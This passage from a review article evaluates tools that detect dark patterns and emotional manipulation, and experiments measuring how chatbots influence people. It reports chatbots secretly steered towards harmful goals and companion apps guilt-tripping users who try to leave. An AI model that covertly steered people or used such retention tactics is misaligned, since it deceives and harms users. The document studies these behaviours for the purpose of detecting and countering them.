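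On the visits it completed, the agent did best with patterns it could observe in one place. It found every case in which something more prominent drew attention away from the privacy controls, and 91% of the cases in which a site added unnecessary steps. But it found only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information, such as instructions in a collapsed section or a link that looks like ordinary text. It found 73% of privacy mazes, in which users must piece together instructions from several places, but nearly four in ten of its flags for them were wrong. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model lost details from earlier pages as the visit went on.

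These misses affect any survey that relies on the agent. It reported hidden information at 21% of the unlabelled brokers whose sites it explored. If its precision and recall were the same there as on the labelled brokers, the real share would be about 44%.

Some errors arose because the task requires judgment. A broker that asks for a government ID may be protecting people from impostors or trying to discourage them. The annotators settled such cases by deciding what was reasonable, so they were judging the design and its likely burden rather than the broker's intent.

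A newer model might retain more information and judge better, but it would still run into CAPTCHAs, which the researchers chose not to bypass. Agents can also be influenced by the designs they are supposed to report. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang found in 2026 that dark patterns can significantly change how web agents behave. A regulator would need more evidence than an agent's flag to bring a case, but at about $0.52 per broker, the agent is cheap enough to select sites for people to examine, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

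### How many patterns the tools cover

Most of these detectors look for only a small share of the dark patterns researchers have identified. Li and colleagues compiled a list of 68 types from 113 publications and compared it with eight detection tools. Together, the tools covered 31 types, or about 46%. No tool covered more than 15, and only two covered that many, including the 2019 crawl, which relied on people to make the final decision. A tool may also cover a type but detect it poorly, as the results for disguised advertisements show.

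The agent has since extended this coverage. Its eight patterns include at least five that none of the eight tools covered: hidden information, privacy mazes, conflicting information, information in an unexpected place, and links or buttons that do not do what they suggest. Adding these five would bring the total to 36 of 68, or 53%.

Such percentages depend heavily on the list. Li and colleagues' list includes infinite scrolling and "cuteness", which not everyone would call dark patterns, and splitting or merging types would change the total. A shortage of examples is a more practical obstacle. The four datasets they examined had 5,561 instances but covered only 30 of the types. Some types are also too vague to label consistently. For example, there is no agreed standard for how complex wording must be to count as "complex language".

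### When reviewers disagree

This vagueness makes detection harder. In *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, Soe, Santos and Slavkovik (2022) tried to train a detector on cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask for consent to data collection, and described the result as negative.

Their data came from 300 news websites in English and Scandinavian languages. Two reviewers had visited each site and independently looked for five broad kinds of dark pattern:

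- nagging, which keeps interrupting the user
- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays relevant information
- interface interference, which makes some choices more prominent than others
- forced action, which makes people do one thing to be allowed to do another

The researchers described each banner with features such as its position on the screen, the number of clicks needed to reject everything, and whether the alternative to "accept" was the same kind of button. They trained a separate classifier for each pattern to predict whether neither, one or both of the reviewers had reported it. Each classifier combined many small decision trees.

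| Pattern | Reported by neither | By one | By both | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | 229 | 68 | 3 | 76% | 72% |
| Obstruction | 50 | 121 | 129 | 43% | 50% |
| Sneaking | 186 | 114 | 0 | 62% | 69% |
| Interface interference | 55 | 109 | 136 | 45% | 57% |
| Forced action | 181 | 88 | 31 | 60% | 63% |

Soe and colleagues compare these accuracies with the 33% expected from random guessing, but a fairer baseline is always choosing the most common label. Across all 300 banners, this baseline would have been more accurate than the program for nagging and only slightly less accurate for forced action. The program's accuracy was measured on a random third of the banners, so differences of a few points mean little.

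The labels were a large part of the problem. The two reviewers reported sneaking on 114 banners between them, but never both on the same one. Their agreement on sneaking was no better than chance, and no program could have learned from these labels what sneaking is. The reviewers had not agreed beforehand on how to identify the patterns. The data-broker study suggests that discussion would have helped, although annotators who discuss their disagreements may partly be agreeing on a convention for unclear cases.

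The detector would have been impractical even with better labels, because some of its features came from reviewers' comments on how clear the options were. A person therefore had to look at each banner before the program could classify it. Soe and colleagues point out that asking that person directly whether the banner has a dark pattern would be more efficient.

They also argue that people disagree about what makes a design "dark". Different disciplines emphasise intention, deception, influence or harm, and interpret each differently. If a dark pattern has to be an attempt to deceive, a detector has to establish that someone intended to deceive, which is hard even for people. If causing harm is enough, the detector needs evidence about users that a banner does not contain.

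A less ambitious approach is to detect specific features that can make a design a dark pattern, such as unequal buttons for accepting and rejecting cookies. This is likely to be more reliable, because two people who count the clicks needed to reject all cookies should get the same number. If a program reported that accepting takes one click and rejecting takes four, anyone could check it.

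## Detecting emotional manipulation in language

"I'm only saying this because I care about you" can introduce an honest warning or an attempt to turn someone against a friend. People use the same words to induce guilt, flatter or feign concern as they do to express sincere disappointment, praise or worry, so a program can rely less on a recognisable style than it can with clickbait. A remark's meaning also depends on the speakers' relationship and earlier conversation. "Go without me, I'll be fine" is considerate the first time, but may be a guilt trip from someone who sulks whenever their partner goes out.

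People find such judgments hard too. For *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026), 25 people annotated 1,021 short texts about teenagers, written by a language model and edited by people. In one, a mother tells her son not to wear ripped jeans to school because nobody will take him seriously and their family has always cared about appearance. An annotator aged 18 or 19 wrote that the mother wanted him to conform and stop expressing himself through clothes, while a communication expert wrote that she wanted him to take better care of his appearance and to fear how people would treat him. Both thought she expressed her intention openly.

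Across all the texts, the annotators' agreement on how clear the intention was had a weighted kappa of only 0.30, where weighting counts large disagreements more than small ones. Their agreement on how clearly influence was present was 0.41. They agreed much better on whether the target gave in, with a kappa of 0.91, but this excludes the many cases they found hard to assess.

### The MentalManip dataset

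Much of the research on detecting manipulation in conversation uses *MentalManip*, a collection of 4,000 film dialogues that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took from online scripts. They define mental manipulation as using language to "influence, alter, or control" someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The condition about benefit keeps the definition from covering acts like cheering up a friend, but it requires annotators to decide whom the speaker is trying to benefit.

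Manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, so the team searched for likely examples using 175 phrases, such as "nobody cares about me", and a classifier trained on dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative. When they checked 1,378 of GPT-4's flags by hand, they agreed with only 464, about a third.

Seventeen students then annotated the selected dialogues, three to each. They decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, could choose from 11 techniques:

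- denial, evasion, rationalisation and feigning innocence
- playing the victim and playing the servant
- shaming or belittling, intimidation, accusation and brandishing anger
- persuasion or seduction

They could also choose from five vulnerabilities that the manipulator might be exploiting: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, an excessive sense of responsibility, and a tendency to over-intellectualise.

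Annotators agreed on whether manipulation was present with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, well above the 0.36 that crowdworkers reached on clickbait tweets. All three annotators agreed on 2,915 dialogues, about 69% of them manipulative, and most later tests use only these. This gives cleaner labels but excludes the dialogues that annotators disagreed on. Even within this set, at least two annotators named the same vulnerability in only 21% of the dialogues.

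Film dialogue is an odd place to look for intent, because the characters have only the intentions that the screenwriter gave them. The annotators also saw only an excerpt of the film. Screenwriters usually want the audience to notice when one character is manipulating another, so real manipulation may be less obvious.

### False alarms

Wang and colleagues noticed that language models tended to mistake rudeness, such as swearing, for manipulation. They gave three models 899 harmless dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 as manipulative, while two versions of Meta's Llama 2 flagged 895 and 879. These counts do not show that rudeness was the cause, especially since the Llama models flagged almost everything. But the team also fine-tuned models on seven existing datasets about toxic speech and mental distress, and this brought no notable improvement in detecting manipulation. That result fits the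 idea that recognising manipulation is a different skill from recognising nastiness.

Identifying specific techniques was harder still. GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the cases of playing the victim, but about 94% of its flags for that technique were wrong. The technique is hard to identify because a person who complains of bad treatment may really have been mistreated.

Later models have done somewhat better overall. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, tested several of them alongside small models that they had trained with their own method, first called MentalMAC and later MentalMAD. In this method, a large "teacher" model prepares the training material:

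1. It combines pairs of dialogues that have the same label into new dialogues, which should keep that label.
2. It explains why each label is correct.
3. It writes wrong explanations and then criticises them. This gives the small model more to learn from harmless dialogues, since there is often little to say about why a conversation is *not* manipulative.

The small model trains first on all of this material, then on labels with explanations, and finally on the yes-or-no answers alone.

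The table compares results on the dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 come from Wang and colleagues. The results for the other three models come from Gao and colleagues, who split the data differently. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Harmless dialogues flagged |
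|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "manipulative" | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 66% | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Chat, prompted | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 75% | 92% | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 77% | 84% | 38% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained with MentalMAD | 79% | 90% | 47% |

GPT-5 Chat was more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo mainly because it answered "manipulative" more often, and that was usually the right answer on this test. It also flagged twice as large a share of the harmless dialogues as GPT-4 Turbo did. The best trained model was about two percentage points ahead of a Llama 2 model from 2024, a gap that could be due to chance because the test had fewer than 600 dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

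A shortage of training examples does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a detector trained on MentalManip reached an AUROC of 0.807, and one trained on only 500 of its dialogues reached 0.792. *ConVAWG* also tested the first detector on a separate set of synthetic conversations about violence against women and girls, which had five levels of escalation. The detector flagged nearly all the conversations at the top three levels, but also 37% of those at the lowest. Some of what it learned therefore carries over to other data, but a threshold that works on MentalManip's film scripts may be wrong elsewhere.

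### Real conversations

Gao and colleagues also built a dataset called ReaMent from 5,000 unscripted conversations in web videos. Their annotators first had to match at least 85% of MentalManip's labels on a sample of 100 dialogues, so the two datasets should reflect a similar idea of manipulation. But the annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52. On the dialogues where all the annotators agreed, GPT-5 Chat was 70.9% accurate, while always answering "manipulative" would have been 70.3% accurate.

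GPT-5 Chat over-flagged film dialogue, but on LegalCon, a set of courtroom exchanges, it missed more than half of the manipulative exchanges and wrongly flagged only about 4 of the 81 harmless ones. The model may associate manipulation with emotional language and so miss it in formal questioning. LegalCon's annotators may also have had a different idea of manipulation. Either way, users can't predict from the film results whether the model will over-flag or under-flag other material.

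MentalMAD helped more on the web videos than on the films. The best small model was 81% accurate on ReaMent, catching 83% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flagging 23% of the harmless ones. But about 70% of the test conversations were manipulative. If only 1% were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 3.5% of the model's flags would be correct. The error rates might well be lower on ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose many of the test dialogues for their suspicious language.

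### Asking about intent first

A person trying to decide whether a conversation is manipulative would probably ask what each speaker wants. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, made GPT-4 do this before giving its answer:

1. The model reads the whole conversation and summarises the first speaker's intent.
2. It reads the conversation again and summarises the second speaker's intent.
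3. It receives the conversation with both summaries and answers whether there is manipulation.

On about 875 MentalManip dialogues, this raised accuracy from 67.7% with an ordinary prompt to 72.6%. GPT-4 missed 130 manipulative dialogues instead of 187, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. It labelled 71 more dialogues manipulative, and on balance 57 of these extra labels were right. Changing 71 of its negative labels at random would have got only about 37 right, so the summaries did help it distinguish manipulative dialogues from the rest.

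This does not mean that GPT-4 had worked out what the speakers intended. Telling it to reason step by step, without focusing on intent, reduced the misses to 159, which accounted for about half of the improvement. The summaries may also contain most of the verdict. If the model writes that one speaker wants to make the other feel guilty enough to stay, it has nearly answered the final question, whether or not the speaker wants that.

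Ma and colleagues had people check the summaries for 50 dialogues, and 82% of the summaries correctly identified the manipulator. However, all 50 dialogues were known to be manipulative, and nearly every one presumably had only two possible manipulators. They did not test whether the summaries were right about what the manipulator wanted, or how often the model would wrongly attribute a manipulative motive to an innocent speaker. The two human annotators initially agreed on who the manipulator was in only 74% of the dialogues.

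Plausible summaries of intent would be enough to produce these results, even if they were wrong. The case that they capture real intent would be stronger if they matched evidence from outside the conversation, or if replacing them with equally plausible but wrong ones made the detector worse. The gain also depends on the model. When Gao and colleagues tried intent-aware prompting with three small models on MentalManip, accuracy fell for all three, in one case from 62% to 46%.

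### Group conversations and speech

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiManip, a dataset meant to be closer to real life, with more than two people talking. It contains 220 dialogues, half of them manipulative, from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*. Contestants have good reasons to manipulate each other and, unlike film characters, have intentions of their own. But five students labelled the dialogues by reading them, and their agreement was 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa). The interviews in which contestants explain their plans to the camera might have been better evidence of what they intended.

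Khanna and colleagues' two-stage prompt, SELF-PERCEPT, first has the model list what each person says and does, including non-verbal behaviour such as sighing and any mismatch between words and actions. The model then uses the list to infer the speakers' attitudes and name any manipulation techniques. GPT-4o named techniques with 42% accuracy using SELF-PERCEPT, compared with 27% using a plain prompt, 34% using step-by-step reasoning and 39% using a prompt with examples. The lead over the prompt with examples is about seven of the 220 dialogues tested. Khanna and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.37 with a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.20, which is impossible if all three scores use the same kind of averaging, so their results need checking. When Gao and colleagues tested SELF-PERCEPT on MentalManip, it helped one small model slightly and made two others worse.

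Tone of voice might reveal insincerity that is not apparent in a transcript. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested detection in speech by converting MentalManip dialogues to audio with text-to-speech software in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that accepts audio, identified only 87 of 250 manipulative clips (34.8%) but correctly classified 74 of 90 harmless ones (82.2%). GPT-4 Turbo had identified at least 68% of the manipulative dialogues in text. People who listened to some of the clips also agreed with one another less than the text annotators had.

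The drop in recall is weaker evidence about speech than it seems. Chen and colleagues compared their result with earlier scores from different models on text. They also chose Qwen after finding that two other audio models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged too many harmless clips, so it is not surprising that Qwen flagged clips less readily. The software voiced each line separately, then joined the lines with pauses of a fifth of a second. Speech made this way probably lacks the signs of insincerity that an actor or a real manipulator might give. Nearly half of the clips that Qwen correctly flagged were labeled "intimidation", which suggests that it mostly detected the more obvious kinds of pressure.

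### When a technique is manipulative

Many detection projects aim to identify persuasion techniques, which seems easier than judging intent. Several SemEval shared tasks (competitions in which teams work on the same data) covered techniques in news articles and memes, and the UNLP 2025 shared task covered them in Telegram posts. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) mentions one SemEval entry on memes, by Nayak and Kosseim, which used fine-tuned models such as BERT. Most of these techniques also have honest uses. For example, a lifeguard who shouts that the current is dangerous is using fear and authority while giving swimmers a good reason to get out of the water.

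The lists of techniques mix honest and dishonest influence. The 20 techniques in IMPACTeen include humour, gratitude and pointing out a similarity, though Szczęsny and colleagues call them techniques of social influence rather than manipulation. The most common manipulation technique in MentalManip is "persuasion or seduction", with about a quarter of the technique labels. Philosophers such as Susser and colleagues, however, contrast persuasion with manipulation.

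ChatbotManip shows how much the definitions matter. Contro and colleagues had three language models write conversations in which a chatbot advises a simulated user on matters such as a purchase or a referendum. They instructed the chatbot to use a particular manipulation tactic, to be persuasive, or just to be helpful. Seven annotators reviewed 553 conversations and found manipulation in 84% of those where the chatbot was told to use a tactic, 75% of those where it was told to be persuasive, and 10% of those where it was told just to be helpful.

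The 75% could mean that these models readily resort to manipulation when told to persuade, as Contro and colleagues conclude, or that the definitions are too broad. Annotators found gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, more often than any other tactic. The instructions defined it as making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A good argument against someone's plan can have the same effect. Agreement among annotators was low for gaslighting, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), compared with 0.61 for manipulation in general.

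Detectors had similar trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.91 for manipulation in general but averaged only 0.62 across all the labels. A much smaller model that Contro and colleagues trained reached 0.81 for manipulation in general. If roughly two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, a program that labeled every conversation manipulative would score about the same. The team considers none of the detectors reliable enough to monitor real conversations.

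One dialogue in MentalManip, apparently from an *X-Men* script, has a speaker telling Logan that survival requires sacrifice and that mutants must protect themselves. The annotators labelled it manipulative, and so did a model trained with MentalMAD, whose explanation listed the emotional appeal, the noble framing and the assumption that Logan shares the speaker's view. The speech has all of these features, but so do many sincere political speeches. The excerpt doesn't show whether the speaker believes what he says or what he is leaving out, which a reader would want to know before deciding whether he is manipulating Logan.

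## Measuring effects on people instead of wording

Readers may never agree on whether the speech to Logan is manipulative, but researchers can test whether speeches like it change people's minds. They randomly assign people either to receive a message or to join a control group, which receives something else, such as neutral information. They then compare the groups on a real choice, like whether people accept cookies, or on a rating that each person gives before and after. For ratings, the estimated effect is:

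effect = average change in the message group − average change in the control group

The control group matters because ratings also change when nobody is trying to influence anyone, for instance because people have had longer to think about the question. If agreement with a statement rises by 15 points after a sales pitch and by 12 points after a neutral conversation, the pitch accounts for only 3 points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to listen to a pitch may already be leaning towards buying.

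### Experiments on interfaces

Interfaces suit such experiments well because researchers can measure a choice that people really make. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. When Nouwens and colleagues removed the opt-out button from cookie banners, consent rose by more than 20 percentage points. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that designs such as hidden information, trick questions and obstruction made people substantially more likely to sign up for services they did not want. In cases like these, the form of a design is a useful guide to its effect, so a program that checks whether a banner has a "reject" button can find a design that changes people's choices without any information about the people.

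Other designs have less predictable effects. Koh and Seah found that countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older shoppers, whereas Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith found no increase from an online countdown clock. The same timer may work on some shoppers and products but not others.

Guo and colleagues also added dark patterns to real websites, mostly shops, and asked 29 people to complete tasks on them. The participants avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirmshaming, fake social proof and forced action more than 85% of the time. The sample is small, and avoidance rates don't show what people would have chosen on a neutral page. If the pattern holds, though, detectors tend to do better on the designs that people already avoid. Confirmshaming has recognisable wording, while the agent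 that audited data brokers missed most cases of hidden information. A tool could therefore score well overall and still miss the designs that change the most choices.

### Belief shift and detector scores

A conversation has no single button that researchers can remove to test its effect, so they usually measure how much people's beliefs shift. In PUPPET, a study by Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

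GPT-4o played one of three roles: an adviser with a hidden harmful aim, an adviser with a hidden beneficial aim, or a neutral assistant. It played each role with and without a profile of the person's personality and values, which made six conditions. At each turn, an adviser with a hidden aim could use one of three tactics drawn at random from a list of 17 that included flattery, guilt and scarcity.

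People whose adviser had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The table shows how GPT-4o's answers to prompts from earlier detection projects, including MentalManip, correlated with the size of each person's shift.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|
| How persuasive the conversation was (1 to 5) | 0.137 |
| Whether it used an unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
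| Truthfulness (1 to 5) | 0.004 |
| Authenticity (1 to 5) | −0.049 |
| Fairness (1 to 5) | 0.018 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar prompt) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (prompt from a courtroom project) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip prompt) | −0.022 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Only the general persuasiveness rating had a statistically clear relationship with belief shift. Its correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. With more than a thousand people, a correlation of 0.1 would probably have been statistically clear too, so sample size alone does not explain the other results.

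These results still don't show that manipulative language has nothing to do with influence, partly because the researchers used the absolute size of the shift, which ignores direction. Someone who moves 20 points towards the adviser's goal counts the same as someone who finds a guilt trip off-putting and moves 20 points away. The average absolute shift was 15.7 points, but the median shift was near zero once direction counted, so many people moved in opposite directions. A fairer test of a manipulation detector would use movement towards the adviser's hidden goal.

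GPT-4o wrote the adviser's side of the conversations and also ran all the detection prompts. A stronger model, or one trained for the task, might have detected more. If GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no prompt the same way for nearly every conversation, as some models did with MentalManip's dialogues, its answers could not have tracked anything that varied between conversations.

Finally, people rated their beliefs only once after the conversation. A single rating depends partly on chance, such as where someone happens to leave the slider, which weakens any correlation. One rating also can't show whether the change lasted until the next day.

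Language models could partly predict the shifts, though, so they were not pure chance. Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46. These correlations are not comparable with the much lower 0.14, because here the shifts had a direction and the models knew the starting rating. That rating alone helps predict the shift, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

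The predictions were also less accurate than the correlations suggest. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change would have been off by 15.7 points, the average absolute shift. The other three models were off by 15.3 to 16.6 points, depending on the model and whether it also saw the person's profile.

### Manipulative cues and success

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to a fair test, because it measured people's movement towards the model's goal. Its 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro under *explicit steering*, which gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. Others talked to it under *non-explicit steering*, which gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive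 people or invent information. The control group instead read cards that were also one-sided, so the results show the effect of conversation relative to one-sided reading.

The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A value of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
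|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief became stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Person changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed some of their bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Among people who started out opposed to the model's goal, about 49% changed sides under explicit steering, 46% under non-explicit steering and 31% after reading the cards. More than tripling the rate of cues made little difference to how many people changed sides, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

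Explicit steering did help in some other cases. In the health experiments, 55% of people changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering and 46% after reading the cards. In finance, it strengthened the existing preferences of 49% of people, compared with 42%. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether extra cues were responsible. The frequency of cues therefore doesn't reliably predict success, though cues may still have an effect.

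Individual cues also had mixed results. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to succeed. But the model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective. Counting errors would also make real relationships look weaker. The language model that counted the cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

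Results for participants in India also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pool the conditions, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus, whatever the model does.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

If cues are a poor guide to success, a hidden goal may be enough. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people, who made hypothetical decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People discussed it with one of three versions of GPT-4o:

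- a neutral adviser
- an adviser with instructions to steer them secretly towards a particular harmful option
- an adviser with the same instructions and a list of established manipulation strategies

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second adviser, 41.5% with the third and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative advisers. The paper gives two figures for the neutral adviser, 28.3% and 35.8%, but the gap is large with either figure.

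Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone can be as effective as one combined with psychological strategies. But the second adviser was also told to consider the person's vulnerabilities and personality and to choose a strategy, and GPT-4o presumably knew plenty of tactics already. The experiment shows that a ready-made list added little, but the adviser may still have relied on tactics. Each combination of adviser and scenario type also had only about 40 people, so a modest benefit from the list could have gone unnoticed.

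The list may have made the influence easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser didn't. A detector that looks for well-known tactics could likewise catch the more obvious adviser and miss one that does just as much harm.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

Stronger evidence that particular wording matters comes from AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots reply when users try to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps, saying goodbye at the end of each. Two of the researchers judged the replies and found 37.4% emotionally manipulative across five of the apps, with rates from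 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found none on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
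|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell (control) | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says it wants to tell the user "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

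Because people received their replies at random, the differences must come from the replies themselves. The most effective reply opens a curiosity gap, as a clickbait headline does. But manipulation may not explain the whole effect. The friendly farewell ended the conversation, while several of the other replies asked a question or invited an answer. An honest question, such as whether the user wanted a summary, might also have kept people a little longer.

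Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they replied politely. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only the next ten minutes of use would count these replies as a success, even though the tactics might lose it users over the next year.

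### Showing people the tactics

If hidden influence works partly because people don't notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who sought advice from a Gemini model with a hidden harmful aim. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged replies that used a tactic. If the person clicked, it highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 had the same adviser without DISARM.

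On average, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's goal, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. The 12-point difference is a reduction of 78%, or half a standard deviation.

The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable than the 78%. The system offered people topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when measured again, even without any influence. This would raise the average in both groups, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them but remains in the 15.3 points on which the percentage is based.

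The tags DISARM displayed came from the adviser's own plan, not from a classifier. Before writing each reply, the adviser had to plan which tactic and aim, if any, it would use. Smith and colleagues chose this design so that a detector's mistakes would not affect the test. The plan is good evidence of what the adviser was trying to do, but the reply may not have carried it out. The evidence that the tags fitted the wording is weak and comes from interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, none of whom rejected a tag outright.

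Smith and colleagues also tried using a language model to infer the tactics and aims from the replies alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. The model's kappas with them were between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. DISARM's success is therefore little evidence of what would happen if an ordinary detector supplied the tags.

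It is also unclear which part of DISARM worked. People saw a general warning, the names of tactics and the adviser's hidden aim, and the warning alone might have made them distrust everything the adviser wrote. DISARM is therefore weaker evidence that particular tactics matter than the farewell experiment is. Tagging replies at random, or tagging an honest adviser, would show whether people were responding to the tactics or had become suspicious in general.

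Even with the tags, only 4.6% of people's messages challenged the adviser's motives, while 40.5% showed no resistance. The more of a person's messages showed no resistance, the further they tended to move towards the adviser's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. That is higher than for any of the detection prompts in PUPPET, although PUPPET measured the shift without regard to direction. People who were easier to persuade may just have argued less, but a program meant to estimate effect should probably read the replies of the person being influenced as well as the influencer's messages.

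### Why effect cannot simply replace form

The same message can affect people very differently, which complicates flagging content by how it changes people's beliefs or choices instead of by its wording. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns, and Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial choices. An average can hide such differences. If a message moves 2% of people by 40 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average shift is only 0.8 points, even though the harm to those few people could be serious.

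Such a small average is also expensive to detect. Let d be the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly this many people:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Smith and colleagues planned for an effect size (d) of 0.35, which requires about 130 people per group. Belief shifts in PUPPET had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so an average shift of 0.8 points would be a d of about 0.036, and detecting it would require about 12,000 people per group. A platform with millions of users could run a few experiments of this size, but not one for every post, and each would mean showing people something the platform suspected was harmful. Experiments are more practical for finding which common designs do the most damage, so that detectors can be built to flag those.

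Measures of effect also count honest persuasion. Sabour and colleagues' neutral adviser led people to switch to the best option in 31.7% of the financial cases and 28.2% of the emotional ones, as a good adviser should. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because either honest persuasion or manipulation may have changed a person's mind. Someone still has to read what the adviser wrote to tell a good argument from a guilt trip.

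Conversely, an attempt at manipulation can fail. If 500 people receive a fake message from their bank and none of them believes it, the message has had no measurable effect on their beliefs, but someone in the next 500 may believe it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so a regulator would not have to wait until someone lost money.

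## Whether intent can be inferred from the content alone

A fake message from a bank seems manipulative even if nobody believes it, presumably because of what the sender was trying to do. But a company's security team may send employees exactly the same message to teach them to recognise fraud. If manipulation depends on the sender's purpose, a detector that receives only the message has to guess at that purpose.

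### Whether manipulation has to be intentional

Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as intentional, and an example from Pepp and colleagues' *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* supports this view. In the example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man named Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him, and the obvious explanation is that the person wasn't trying to influence him.

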